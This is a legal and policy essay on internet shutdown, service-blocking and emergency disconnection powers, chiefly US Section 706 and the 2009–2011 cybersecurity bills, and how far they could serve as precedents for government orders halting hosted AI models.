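# Internet shutdown and emergency disconnection powers as precedents for halting AI services

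## What a disconnection order does and to whom it is addressed

A disconnection order is a public authority's command to cut people off from a communications service, or to cut a machine or software off from a network. Governments held such powers long before the internet. A US President may close wire and radio facilities, and officials in India suspend mobile data. Courts in several countries have made network operators block a single website or app, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, directs federal bodies to disconnect compromised systems. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers after a US government directive, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Members of Congress have since proposed a standing power to order AI systems offline.

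Internet shutdown and emergency disconnection powers have been used before, so we can ask which of their features made them work or fail, and which of those features carry over to AI services. Both answers depend largely on where an order takes effect between the user and the service, and on who has to carry it out.

Writers define "shutdown" differently. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), written for Access Now, a digital-rights group that campaigns against shutdowns, applies the term to any deliberate interference with person-to-person communication. Under that definition, blocking WhatsApp is a shutdown but blocking Wikipedia is censorship. The Oxford Internet Institute distinguishes blackouts, network shutdowns, platform blockages and slowdowns. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing legal powers. Here, a shutdown is a deliberate, government-ordered loss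 of internet or phone service in an area or a whole country. A service block is an order that makes network operators stop access to one website, app or platform while the rest of the internet works. Throttling slows a connection or service, sometimes until it is unusable, without cutting it off.

### One request, from a phone to a model and back

Suppose a nurse in Lisbon asks an assistant app on her phone to translate a leaflet for a patient. The app uses a hosted model, meaning an AI model that runs on its provider's servers and that users reach over a network. No part of the model is on her phone, so if the servers are in Virginia, her request has to travel there and the translation has to travel back.

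The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's overall technical design, published *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues) in 2016. The paper divides such a journey into three kinds of component: the endpoints (here the phone and the server), the networks between them, and the lookup services that help one endpoint find the other. Anyone who wants to stop the exchange has to control at least one of these, and most parties control only one or two.

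The request to the assistant goes first by radio to a cell tower. An authority can have the tower powered down or cut the electricity to the whole district. It can also order the phone company to stop mobile data but leave voice calls working. Björksten notes that cutting the power works immediately and reliably, but also shuts off everything else that needs electricity, including street lights and heating. The area loses all online services at once, including the assistant.

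The request passes from the tower to the nurse's internet service provider, which connects her to the rest of the internet. The provider can install filtering devices that inspect passing traffic and drop some of it. Her question is encrypted, so the devices cannot read the text. They can still detect each packet's size, the time it was sent, and its destination IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. This is enough information to block or throttle a known service. When each provider runs its own filters, blocking is often uneven because companies interpret the same order differently.

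Before the phone can send the question, it needs the server's IP address, but the app has only a name, such as assistant.example. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates such names into IP addresses. The nurse's provider normally runs the DNS server that her phone consults, so a government can order the provider to return a false address or none. Users can get round this fairly easily by switching to a DNS server elsewhere. An order can also go to the organisation that keeps the master records for all names ending in, say, ".com". The name then stops working in every country, as do email and any other services that use it. Governments increasingly block names and addresses for purposes ranging from copyright enforcement to suppressing alleged disinformation, according to i2Coalition's *DNS at Risk* (2025). i2Coalition is a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, which have their own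 reasons to resist such orders.

Once the address is known, the request crosses the networks between Lisbon and Virginia, which pass it towards its destination in a process called routing. Large networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. An operator under orders can withdraw its announcements, or set its routers to discard all traffic to and from a list of networks. These methods suit a nationwide cut better than one in a single neighbourhood, because routing systems try to send traffic around local gaps. The changes take time to spread, and just as long to undo. They can also affect other countries, as when Pakistan's attempt to block YouTube at home in 2008 took the site down worldwide for about two hours.

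Network operators can also block a service at the server's end by refusing all traffic to its IP address. Several unrelated services may share that address, and the block cuts them off too. Loss of access to lawful services that an order did not target is known as overblocking. The provider can evade the block by moving the service to a new address and changing one DNS record, after which the block affects only the other services at the old address.

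The nurse can get around most disruptions along this stretch with a virtual private network (VPN), which carries her traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a machine elsewhere that forwards it. Her provider can see that she is connected to the VPN but not that she is using the assistant. VPNs are the most common form of circumvention, the general term for the ways people keep or regain access. A VPN fails if the provider blocks it too or if the tower has no power.

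Once the request arrives, the company that runs the assistant checks the nurse's account. It can refuse service to her alone or to everyone in a category, without affecting any other website. But it can only single out users by what it knows about them. The June 2026 directive concerned foreign nationals, and a company that has never asked for its customers' nationality cannot sort them by it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore advises AI developers to evaluate whether they need controls for this.

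The model runs only after the account check. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, are in the servers' memory, and the computation that turns a question into an answer is called inference. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would require a company to be able to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill's milder steps include slowing inference, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to an earlier version. A company under an emergency order would also have to preserve the weights, so it could restart a stopped model.

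The response then travels back to Lisbon, and blocking it is as effective as blocking the request. The response often takes a different route through the networks than the request, so a filter on one route may receive traffic in only one direction. This is one reason filtering is harder in a country with many connections to the outside than in one with a single cable.

### Who has to carry out the order

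The legal powers are more usefully grouped by who receives the order than by technique. Shutdown and service-blocking orders go to network operators, the phone companies and internet providers that carry traffic. A disconnection directive goes to an organisation that uses a system and requires it to disconnect specified equipment or software from its own network. A halt order goes to the provider of an AI system, which must suspend, restrict or shut down the system. Suppose, for example, that the nurse's hospital has also built the same model into its ward software.

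| Order | Who must act | Who loses the assistant | The model in Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown in Lisbon | Phone companies and internet providers serving the city | Everyone in the city, together with all their other online services | Keeps running |
| Service block in Portugal | Network operators across the country | Users in Portugal, except those who circumvent the block | Keeps running |
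| Disconnection directive | The hospital | Staff who use the ward software; the nurse's own phone still works | Keeps running |
| Halt order | The provider | The users whom the order covers, or all users in all countries | Stops if the order extends to inference; otherwise runs for the remaining users |

An order to network operators does not affect the model itself. It does not even reliably stop work that the nurse has already begun, since a task she has handed to the servers can continue without her phone. This hardly matters to a government that wants to keep people from talking to each other, because cutting the connection does that, but it matters a great deal to one worried about what an AI system is doing. How far a national shutdown could affect such a system depends on where the servers are.

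Governments nevertheless often turn to network operators, largely because of jurisdiction. Portugal can give orders to Portuguese phone companies, but it has much less hold over a company whose staff and servers are in Virginia. If that company declines to act, Portugal can still order the network operators to block the service. Barnes and colleagues observe that authorities turn to blocking elsewhere partly because services refuse to block things at their own end. Filtering in the network needs the consent of neither the user nor the service, which some authorities consider its main advantage. The lack of consent also makes it weaker, because both ends still want to communicate and so have a motive to find a way round it. The tools for doing so get better the longer a block lasts.

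Barnes and colleagues conclude that, on technical grounds, the best way to block a service, if it has to be blocked, is to disable it at the server. This doesn't require breaking encryption or disrupt unrelated services, and the service can't evade the block by changing its address. Their paper predates today's hosted models, but the argument is based on the ordinary client-server arrangement, which hosted models also use.

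The same paper gives a reason for caution about halt orders. A block by an application's provider can affect users across the entire internet, while people tend to object least to blocks whose effects are narrow and stay within the territory of whoever set the policy. A halt order from Washington may name one specific service but cut off all its users, wherever they live. A nurse in Lisbon who uses the service to translate would lose it because of a foreign government's decision, and a VPN would not restore her access because the model itself would have stopped running.

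All this assumes that whoever receives the order can stop the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so others can run copies outside the developer's control. If the hospital keeps such a copy on its own server, a request from the ward never leaves the building, and an order to the phone companies or the original developer has no effect on it. Only the hospital can turn it off, and a government that wanted to stop every copy would have to find and compel every holder. Some companies also host open-weight models for paying customers. A halt order to one of them would stop the service on its machines but not other copies.

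### Six questions for each power

Two orders to the same addressee may still have little in common as law. Six questions bring out the differences.

Depending on the statute, the trigger for a disconnection order may be a war, a public emergency, a company's disobedience of a court, or a known compromise of equipment. If the statute names an event, people can check afterwards whether it happened. A test such as "public safety" is much harder to check, and officials can stretch it. Dormant powers, at the opposite extreme, remain in force although governments rarely or never use them.

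A president, a minister, a district official, an agency head or a judge may make the decision to disconnect. The person who signs the order seldom configures the equipment, and an aim usually passes through a law, a regulation and a company's internal policy before an engineer acts on it. Barnes and colleagues describe each of these steps as a possible source of unintended consequences.

An order's reach has to be measured in both people and services. Powering down a cell tower cuts a few people off from everything they do online, while withdrawing a hosted model removes one service from users everywhere. Some authorities cut off everything except an allowlist, a set of approved sites or users. Substitutes also matter. People who lose one messaging app can often move to a rival, and the nurse may have a second assistant on her phone, which makes the order less harmful to her and perhaps also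 less effective.

Some disconnection orders have an end date, with or without the possibility of renewal, and others remain in force until someone lifts them. While a service block is in force, the operators' lists also need updating, because services change their names and addresses.

A court may have to approve a disconnection order beforehand, may hear a challenge later, or may have no role. Courts and human rights bodies commonly apply a proportionality test, under which a restriction must suit its aim, be no wider than needed, and do no more harm than the aim justifies. An order can be reviewed only if someone knows it exists. Throttling is hard to review because, as Björksten points out, users in many countries cannot tell it from a poor connection and officials can deny having done anything.

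If a disconnection order has an end date, service resumes by default on that date. The alternative is a restoration condition, a stated test that must be met before service may resume. Such tests are hard to write. Barnes and colleagues note that when operators block a computer because attackers have taken it over, it may not be clear from outside when its owner has repaired it. An order against an AI model because of a flaw in its safeguards raises the same difficulty, since somebody has to specify what repair would be enough and who will check it.

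## The US President's power to close communications facilities under Section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the US President to close or take over private communications facilities. The President can act against wire facilities only during a war or threat of war, but can act against radio in a much wider range of emergencies. Congress originally numbered the provision 606, and the federal code still lists it as 47 U.S.C. 606, so lawyers use both numbers. *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a JURIST article by a telecommunications lawyer, describes the power as "rarely (if ever) invoked". Congress last changed the provision's substance in 1951.

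### What each subsection allows

The official text, in GovInfo's *Title 47*, has eight subsections, lettered (a) to (h). Three of them give the President power over networks.

| | Priority power (a) | Radio power (c) | Wire power (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A war in which the United States is engaged | A proclaimed war, threat of war, "public peril or disaster" or other national emergency, or the need to preserve US neutrality | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States |
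| What the President may order | Carriers must put defence traffic first | Suspension of rules, closure, or government use and control | Suspension of rules, closure, or government use and control |
| When the power ends | With the war | No fixed limit | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress votes to end it |

The priority power applies to carriers, the companies that transmit other people's messages. The President can direct them personally, through a delegate, or through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications. A carrier that obeys cannot be penalised or held liable for favouring defence traffic. The subsection does not let the President close anything, but on a congested network lower-priority messages may arrive too late to be useful.

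Under the radio power, the President may suspend or amend FCC rules, close any radio station and have its equipment removed, or hand the station to a government department. The step must be necessary for national security or defence in the President's own judgement. The wire power permits the same steps against "any facility or station for wire communication", but in narrower circumstances.

Section 706 lets Congress end the wire power early by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without the President's signature, but this provision is probably no longer valid. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot alter legal rights by a vote that bypasses the President. The case did not concern Section 706, but its reasoning appears to cover concurrent resolutions, so Congress would probably have to pass an ordinary law, over a veto if necessary.

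Subsection (e) requires compensation for the government's "use or control" of a facility. On that wording, an owner whose facility the President closes but does not take over has no claim under the section, and would have to argue that the closure was a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment. Where compensation is due, the President sets the amount and certifies it to Congress. An owner who thinks the amount too low receives 75 per cent of it and may sue for more.

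A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of at most $5,000, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum rises to $20,000 and 20 years for anyone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A large company could easily afford the fine, so the threat of prison for its managers is probably a stronger reason to comply.

No judge has to approve an order under Section 706. The President also does not have to give Congress advance notice, as former FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel pointed out in remarks reported in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. An executive order delegates most of the powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the President must first make the required proclamations and findings.

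Rosenworcel also contrasted the two triggers. The contrast matters for anyone who goes online by phone, because phones connect to cell towers by radio. The radio power would therefore govern that link, and a hurricane could count as a "disaster". FEMA's training page *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* also connects cellular providers with the "public peril or disaster" wording. Beyond the tower, traffic usually travels over fibre, which fits the Act's definition of wire communication well because the definition includes any "wire, cable, or other like connection". The President could therefore close a home fibre line or a long-distance cable only during a state or threat of war, but could apparently stop mobile data in a lesser emergency by closing the towers.

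### What presidents have seized or closed

The words "public peril or disaster" go back to the Radio Act of 1912, under which licences allowed the President to seize or close radio stations at such times. Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher who has worked at the FCC, traces this history in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*. During the First World War, President Wilson used the 1912 Act to put all US radio stations under the Navy, as the law professor David Opderbeck recounts in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*

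Wilson needed new legislation to take over wire systems, and Congress passed a joint resolution on 16 July 1918 that let him take possession of telegraph, telephone, marine cable and radio systems for the rest of the war. His proclamations appear in the appendix to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941). He used the first to take over every telegraph and telephone system in the country from midnight on 31 July 1918 and place them under the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson. He used the second to take over the marine cables of American companies on 2 November, nine days before the armistice.

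Both proclamations kept the existing managers running the systems as usual until Burleson ordered otherwise, and allowed regular dividends to continue. Wilson wanted messages to keep moving under government control, so the largest wire seizure in US history is a poor guide to how a closure would work.

Courts have declined to review how the President used his power to take over communications systems. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review a complaint about how the President had used his discretion, as opposed to whether he had the power at all. In *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, a federal court in New York declined to examine his specific purposes in taking the cables.

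The 1934 Act gave the President power to close radio stations but not wire facilities. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House committee recommended extending the power to wire facilities. It reasoned that radio circuits often connected with wire circuits, so control over only one would be incomplete. Negotiating with each owner in an emergency would also be too slow, because there were several thousand independent telephone companies, as well as firms in other businesses that owned their own lines. The committee added that no agency planned to run communications systems in general. Congress enacted the wire power in January 1942.

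It is less clear how far President Roosevelt used these powers. On 10 December 1941 he issued an executive order on the use and control of radio stations and on priority for communications, and he exercised his radio powers through a board of military and civilian officials. He therefore used the powers to some extent, but the order is not evidence that anyone closed a station. An opinion piece in Reason describes an exchange on 11 December between Roosevelt's press secretary, Stephen Early, and the FCC chairman, James Fly, as the closest the country came to a government takeover of electronic communications under the section. President Truman revoked the wartime orders in 1947.

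The Korean War prompted the 1951 amendment. The Defense Department feared that enemy aircraft and missiles could home in on American radio signals, and asked for power over any "device" that emitted radiation suitable for navigation. David Smith, who represented radio and television manufacturers, warned senators that this wording could cover an electric razor or an oil heater. He proposed a limit based on how far away a device could be detected. Congress accordingly limited the power over devices to those suitable as a navigational aid "beyond five miles", as the US Army lawyer Laura West recounts in *Building Cyber Walls* (2021).

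For the rest of the Cold War, Section 706 figured mainly in plans for keeping the government running through a nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union. According to Conaty, officials in the Bush administration rediscovered it as a possible tool in the war on terror.

### Whether the power reaches the internet

Rosenworcel said that no one had directly applied Section 706 to the internet, so the argument over whether it covers the internet depends on the text and what Congress meant by it. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs gave the broadest official reading in a 2010 report on a cybersecurity bill. Opderbeck quotes the committee's view that the President may take over wire communications and, if he chooses, "shut a network down". The committee was unsure whether the President could order anything less, such as blocking one malicious signature (the pattern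 that identifies an attack). It also doubted that the power extended to companies outside the communications sector, and gave a power station as an example.

The bill's sponsors had a reason to read the old law broadly, because this let them present their own bill as a restraint on the President. But others also read it this way. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, argued in Route Fifty's *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934* (2010) that the only kill switch was the one already in the 1934 Act. A senior official at the Department of Homeland Security also told Congress that the section addressed presidential emergency authority.

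Opderbeck is more cautious. He ties the question of whether Section 706 covers the internet to the FCC's authority over internet providers, which the agency had asserted to enforce net neutrality, the principle that providers should not interfere with the content they carry. If the FCC can regulate the internet under the Communications Act, the President's emergency powers under the same Act may also cover it. Supporters of net neutrality may therefore have strengthened a presidential power that many of them opposed. Opderbeck wants Congress to define and limit the power expressly, according to the network layer and the type of measure.

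West argues that existing law does not give the President a clear power to shut down the internet. She starts with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In his concurrence, Justice Jackson wrote that the President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against what Congress wants.

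West also draws on the history of the radio power. The drafters in 1934 chose the word "stations" over "systems" because they thought "systems" would let the President shut down entire telephone and radio systems. In 1951 Congress excluded everyday devices with the five-mile limit. West concludes that Congress has excluded both components of the internet, which are personal devices and the network systems that join them. She also argues that the FCC's 2018 decision to stop regulating broadband as a public utility left no rules for the President to suspend.

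This is a good argument against using the radio power to shut down the whole internet, but it has gaps. The five-mile limit most naturally applies to "device" and not to radio stations, and West leaves open whether the President could close cell towers. The President also has options besides suspending rules, since the text allows closure whether or not the FCC has any rules in force. Opderbeck distinguishes provisions that depend on existing regulations from those that need not.

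The larger gap in West's analysis is the power over wire communications, which she covers mostly in a footnote. She notes that this power requires a state or threat of war, which few cyberattacks would amount to, and she places the internet in a separate legal category of "electronic communications", which comes from a surveillance statute. But the cables and exchanges that carry internet traffic still look like wire facilities under the 1934 Act's own definition, so in a war the President would have a strong textual case for closing them.

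The law has also changed since West wrote. She expected courts to accept the FCC's classification of broadband under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in 2024. The FCC reversed its classification the same year, but in January 2025 a federal appeals court set the new rules aside, deciding for itself that broadband providers offer an "information service". West's classification therefore still holds, though it now rests on the court's own reading of the statute rather than on deference to the FCC.

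West's constitutional objection applies to both wire and radio. A shutdown would deprive people of their First Amendment right to receive information, and the Supreme Court has said that it does not defer to the government's reading of that amendment even when national security is at stake. West expects network owners to seek injunctions, and thinks the litigation could delay an emergency shutdown until it no longer served its purpose. The 1919 cases weigh against her objection, but they concerned control of telephone and cable companies, and the government was keeping those services running.

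### Slowing traffic without closing anything

Conaty considers the priority power more dangerous than an on-off switch. He argues that a President could use it to degrade online platforms that the administration considers hostile to national security, or to slow the data centres behind them. He points out that the subsection does not define "war", and that the FCC's rules define a wartime emergency circularly, as one that permits the use of the President's war powers. In *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. FCC*, one of the few cases on the subsection, the court rejected a company's objection after the FCC reassigned radio bands without the usual public consultation.

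Conaty's scenario depends on a broad reading of the text. The subsection lets the President prioritise essential defence traffic, which is different from deliberately slowing one website on a network with spare capacity. It also applies only during a war, whereas the wire power can be used when there is only a threat of war. And it binds carriers, a term that may not cover companies selling internet access if the 2025 appeals court ruling stands. Conaty worries that future officials and courts may read the subsection broadly anyway. He wants Congress to tie "war" to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on committing US forces to hostilities, and to add free-speech protections and a fast route to court.

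### Whether it reaches a data centre running an AI model

None of these writers considers whether Section 706 covers an AI data centre, so any answer is an inference from the Act's definitions in 47 U.S.C. 153. The Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds between two points by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition also includes the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", such as those for receiving and forwarding messages. The Act defines "station" as a radio station, so a data centre would have to count as a "facility" for wire communication to be covered.

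The Lisbon nurse's translation assistant runs in a building in Virginia. Fibre enters the building and ends at optical equipment and routers, which pass her request to the servers. The fibre and routers easily fit the definition. It should not matter that the owner isn't a phone company, because the 1941 House committee specifically had in mind wire facilities owned by firms in other businesses.

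The processors that run the model are a harder case. A government lawyer could argue that they are part of the communication because they receive text and send text back. But the nurse sends her leaflet to have it translated, so the transmission is incidental to the computing. The FCC drew a similar line in a series of decisions called the Computer Inquiries, which left services that process a subscriber's information outside its regulation. The 2010 Senate committee's doubt about power stations suggests the same distinction, since a power station's communications lines do not make its turbines a wire facility.

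In a war, the President could probably use Section 706 to close a data centre's network connections, but would have a weak case for ordering its processors off. A nurse using an AI assistant hosted there would lose access to it, but work already inside the building, including the training of new models, could continue. Every other business that relied on those connections would also go offline, and the AI company could serve the same model from another site until the President closed that one too. Section 706 also sets no condition for restoring service, such as proof that the company has repaired the model.

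Government control might be more precise than closure. In 1918 Postmaster General Burleson could give orders to the telephone companies through their own managers. A department in control of a data centre could similarly tell the centre's engineers to stop one model and leave everything else running. The owner would be entitled to compensation. But this approach would work only if a court accepted that the processors are part of a wire facility, which is the weakest point in the government's case.

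The President's power over radio under Section 706 would not be enough to shut down a data centre. It covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation only if they could serve as navigational aids from more than five miles away, and processors could not. The President could close a satellite dish or microwave link on the roof, but the data centre's fibre connection would still work.

The President can close the fibre only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A President might do so after a foreign government used a stolen model to attack the United States. *Dakota Central* suggests that judges would be slow to second-guess the proclamation, although the country was actually at war in that case. An AI accident with no foreign adversary is harder to fit under this power. It might well be a "public peril or disaster", but Congress included those words only in the power over radio.

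## The 2010 "internet kill switch" bill and later attempts to limit presidential power

Between 2009 and 2011, US senators proposed several bills that would have given the President a new emergency power for responding to cyberattacks. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch", and Congress passed none of the bills. In 2020, other members of Congress proposed bills to limit the President's existing powers under Section 706, but those did not pass either.

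### The 2009 Rockefeller-Snowe bill

In April 2009, Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2009. Section 18(2), as quoted by VentureBeat, would have let the President declare a cybersecurity emergency and order "the limitation or shutdown of Internet traffic" to or from any compromised federal or critical infrastructure network.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, objected that this was an "unfettered power". Its statement, which appears in beSpacific's *Senate Staff Working Draft of Cybersecurity Act of 2009*, added that the President could disconnect any critical infrastructure system on national security grounds. Scientific American's *Conspiracy theory* countered that the bill gave the President no power to stop all internet traffic. Both had a point, because the shutdown clause covered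 only traffic to and from particular systems but set no time limit and no test for what counted as an emergency.

Ellen Doneski, who ran the Senate Commerce Committee's staff for Rockefeller, admitted that the language was "imperfect". She said in Computerwoche's *Network shutdown bill faces changes, aide says* that the sponsors had wanted to settle who had final authority for protecting US networks. An August redraft (U.S. Senate, 2009) dropped the shutdown wording and tied the President's role to "an immediate threat to strategic national interests". Rockefeller reported an amended version to the full Senate in December 2010, shortly before that Congress ended, and the Senate never voted on it.

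### What S. 3480 would have allowed

Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a second bill, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act (S. 3480), on 10 June 2010. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), describes a simulated cyberattack that a think tank ran that February. Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, played the attorney general and warned several times that no settled law defined what the President could order private companies to do.

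Both the bill as introduced and the version the committee amended on 24 June limited the emergency power to "covered critical infrastructure" (U.S. Senate, 2010). A system qualified only if the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had put it on a priority list and it was part of the country's non-federal information networks or depended on them to run reliably.

DHS reserved that list for systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. It looked for some combination of more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion in economic damage in the first year, evacuations lasting over a month, and severe harm to national security capabilities. These figures were the department's own interpretation. The committee expected DHS to keep applying a similar standard but did not write them into the bill.

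The President could declare a national cyber emergency if someone was exploiting, or about to exploit, a security weakness in a way that threatened the networks on which covered systems relied. The attacker could be "any individual or entity", so the power did not require a war. The declaration did not need a judge's approval, but it had to name the systems it applied to. The President also had to report it to congressional committees before any orders went out or, if there was no time, as soon as possible afterwards.

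The director of a new cybersecurity centre in DHS would then order operators to carry out response plans they had already prepared. After that, the director could impose any "emergency measures or actions" necessary to keep the covered systems running reliably or to limit the consequences of a disruption. Operators had to comply immediately. They could propose an alternative, but had to follow the original order until the director approved the change. Operators that disobeyed faced a civil penalty of unspecified size. The bill protected those that complied in good faith from most resulting lawsuits, but its emergency section did not reimburse their costs.

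The committee's amendments made the power narrower in several respects:

| | As introduced | As amended in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Least disruptive means feasible | Judged by the effect on the covered system | Judged also by the effect on the country's wider information networks |
| Duration | 30 days, renewable every 30 days without limit | 30 days, renewable up to a limit unless Congress approves more |
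| Traffic only passing through a covered network | No specific protection | The director may restrict it only if no other measure would work |
| Government control of a covered system | No express ban | Banned |
| Operator's alternative measure | Must address the weakness | Must work at least as well as the director's measure |

Under the least-disruptive-means rule, the director could not have ordered a power company to disconnect its whole control network if the company could stop an attack by blocking one malicious signature. But the director would also have decided which measures were feasible, and an operator that disagreed would still have had to comply in the meantime.

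The committee described the new time limit as 120 days, but the clause can also be read as allowing 150, because it provides for an initial 30 days, a 30-day extension and then up to three "additional" 30-day periods. Any further extension would require a joint resolution of Congress and could last no more than another 120 days. The bill sped up the vote on such a resolution, in part by capping Senate debate at 10 hours. Measures under the amended S. 3480 would therefore end unless Congress acted to keep them, unlike the wire power in Section 706, which Congress would have to act to end early.

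A halt order against an AI system could use these limits on scope and time, but not the same trigger. DHS would list a system because its failure would be catastrophic, whereas a government would want to halt an AI model because of what the model does while it is working. Suppose attackers used the hosted model in Virginia to break into an American power grid. The director could order the grid's operator to block the attack or disconnect its equipment, but could order the AI company to stop the model only if DHS had listed the company's servers too.

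### Whether the bill contained a kill switch

In a letter to the sponsors on the day of the committee vote, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2010) called the bill thoughtful and welcomed many of the amendments, but objected that the emergency section did not specify what the government could compel operators to do. The bill's text supports this objection, since it states what the emergency measures must achieve and rules out a few, but does not list the measures it permits.

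The sponsors were more specific about federal agencies. If an agency failed to fix a significant risk, the director could isolate its network until it took the necessary corrective steps. The sponsors specified neither a measure nor a condition for restoring service in the emergency power over private operators, although disconnecting a private company's network could do far more damage.

Critics also claimed that the bill would let the President shut down the entire internet. The sponsors denied this in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a fact sheet that emphasised that DHS could list only specific systems and assets. The bill gave no general power to shut everything down, but the fact sheet included parts of telecommunications networks among the systems that DHS might list, and the amended bill let the director restrict other people's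 traffic on those networks as a last resort. CDT thought this implied some authority to shut down or limit internet traffic, but welcomed the clause because it narrowed that authority. A nationwide shutdown would have required DHS to list enough of the country's networks and the director to conclude that nothing milder would work.

The sponsors also argued that Section 706 already gave the President a broader power, and that their bill would make him "far less likely" to use that power. This was only partly right. The wire power allows more drastic steps and can last much longer, but it requires a state or threat of war, whereas S. 3480 could have applied to an attack by a criminal gang or a single hacker. The committee also intended S. 3480 to cover milder measures and non-communications companies that it doubted Section 706 reached. The bill would therefore have added to the President's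 powers in the situations most likely to arise.

The bill would also have left Section 706 in force. A president with the bill's more precise powers might well have avoided using the drastic ones in Section 706, but the emergency section did not require this.

Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, who shared the sponsors' view of Section 706, told Route Fifty that S. 3480 only authorised the kind of filtering that internet providers do every day, but coordinated nationally. Filtering was probably the most likely use of the power, and the committee gave blocking a malicious signature as an example, but the bill did not limit the director to filtering. Paller also quoted the radio power in Section 706 to support his case, but that power applies poorly to the cables that carry most internet traffic.

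Some businesses were less worried about a kill switch than about being unable to go to court. Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a coalition of online companies, complained in eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* that a company could not sue to get its systems off the DHS list. CDT made the same complaint. The amended bill let companies appeal within the government but not challenge an unfavourable decision in federal court.

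### Egypt's shutdown and the 2011 redraft

S. 3480 lapsed when that Congress ended. In January 2011, as its sponsors prepared to reintroduce it, the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access to silence protests against President Hosni Mubarak. According to Bloomberg (2011), the shutdown prompted some businesses and consumer groups to oppose giving a US President such authority. The sponsors replied that their bill was nothing like Egypt's action, and called the 1934 law a "crude sledgehammer".

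They introduced the redraft on 17 February as the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act (S. 413). Bloomberg found it almost identical to the 2010 bill apart from two changes. The new bill declared that neither the President nor any other federal official had authority to shut down the internet, and it let companies challenge their place on the DHS list in court. The CNET journalist Declan McCullagh (2011) noted that companies could bring those suits only in the District of Columbia. He added that the bill barred the use of existing powers, including Section 706, to "shut down the Internet", but did not otherwise limit them.

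The ban on shutting down the internet answered the "kill switch" slogan better than it answered CDT's objection. It would have made a national shutdown like Egypt's clearly unlawful, but an order to disconnect one company's network, or all the networks in one city, would not clearly have counted as shutting down "the Internet". The redraft also kept the President's power to declare a cyber emergency and act against an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Senators re-introduce cybersecurity bill, with key difference*.

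Court review of the DHS list was a more practical safeguard, because a company could challenge its listing before any emergency arose. It would have helped less if a company accepted its listing but thought a particular emergency order excessive. Civil liberties groups continued to oppose any broad government authority over the internet, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011).

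S. 413 went no further than a Senate committee hearing in May 2011, according to LegiScan's *US SB413*. The kill-switch controversy was probably only part of the reason. The 2009 and 2010 bills both reached the full Senate in the last weeks of a Congress, which left little time for a vote. All the bills also covered much more than emergencies, and S. 3480 and S. 413 would have made companies meet federal security requirements in normal times.

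In 2012 Lieberman and Collins tried again with a cybersecurity bill that left out the emergency power, the supposed kill switch. The bill still failed to get the 60 votes it needed to proceed in the Senate, after business groups and many Republicans objected to new regulation.

### The 2020 proposals to limit Section 706

In 2020 a bipartisan group including Senator Rand Paul proposed the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which aimed to take away the President's older power under Section 706 to close or control communications networks.

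Representative Anna Eshoo's Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act would have kept the President's shutdown power under Section 706 but made it much harder to use. Her office accepted that a President might one day need this power. Its document on the bill, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, explains that the internet is too decentralised for anyone to shut it down directly, but that a President might use Section 706 to order internet providers to stop operating indefinitely.

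Eshoo's bill would have let the President act only when necessary to protect against an "imminent and specific threat" to human life or national security. The action would also have had to be narrowly tailored and the least restrictive way to deal with the threat. This test would have applied to every power in Section 706, including the radio power, which has a much wider trigger.

The President would have had to notify congressional leaders, senior officials and the FCC within 12 hours of acting, or the order would lapse. Even with notice, the order would lapse after another 48 hours unless three-fifths of each chamber, including at least a quarter of the minority party's members, voted to approve it. Congressional leaders could agree to extend the 48 hours.

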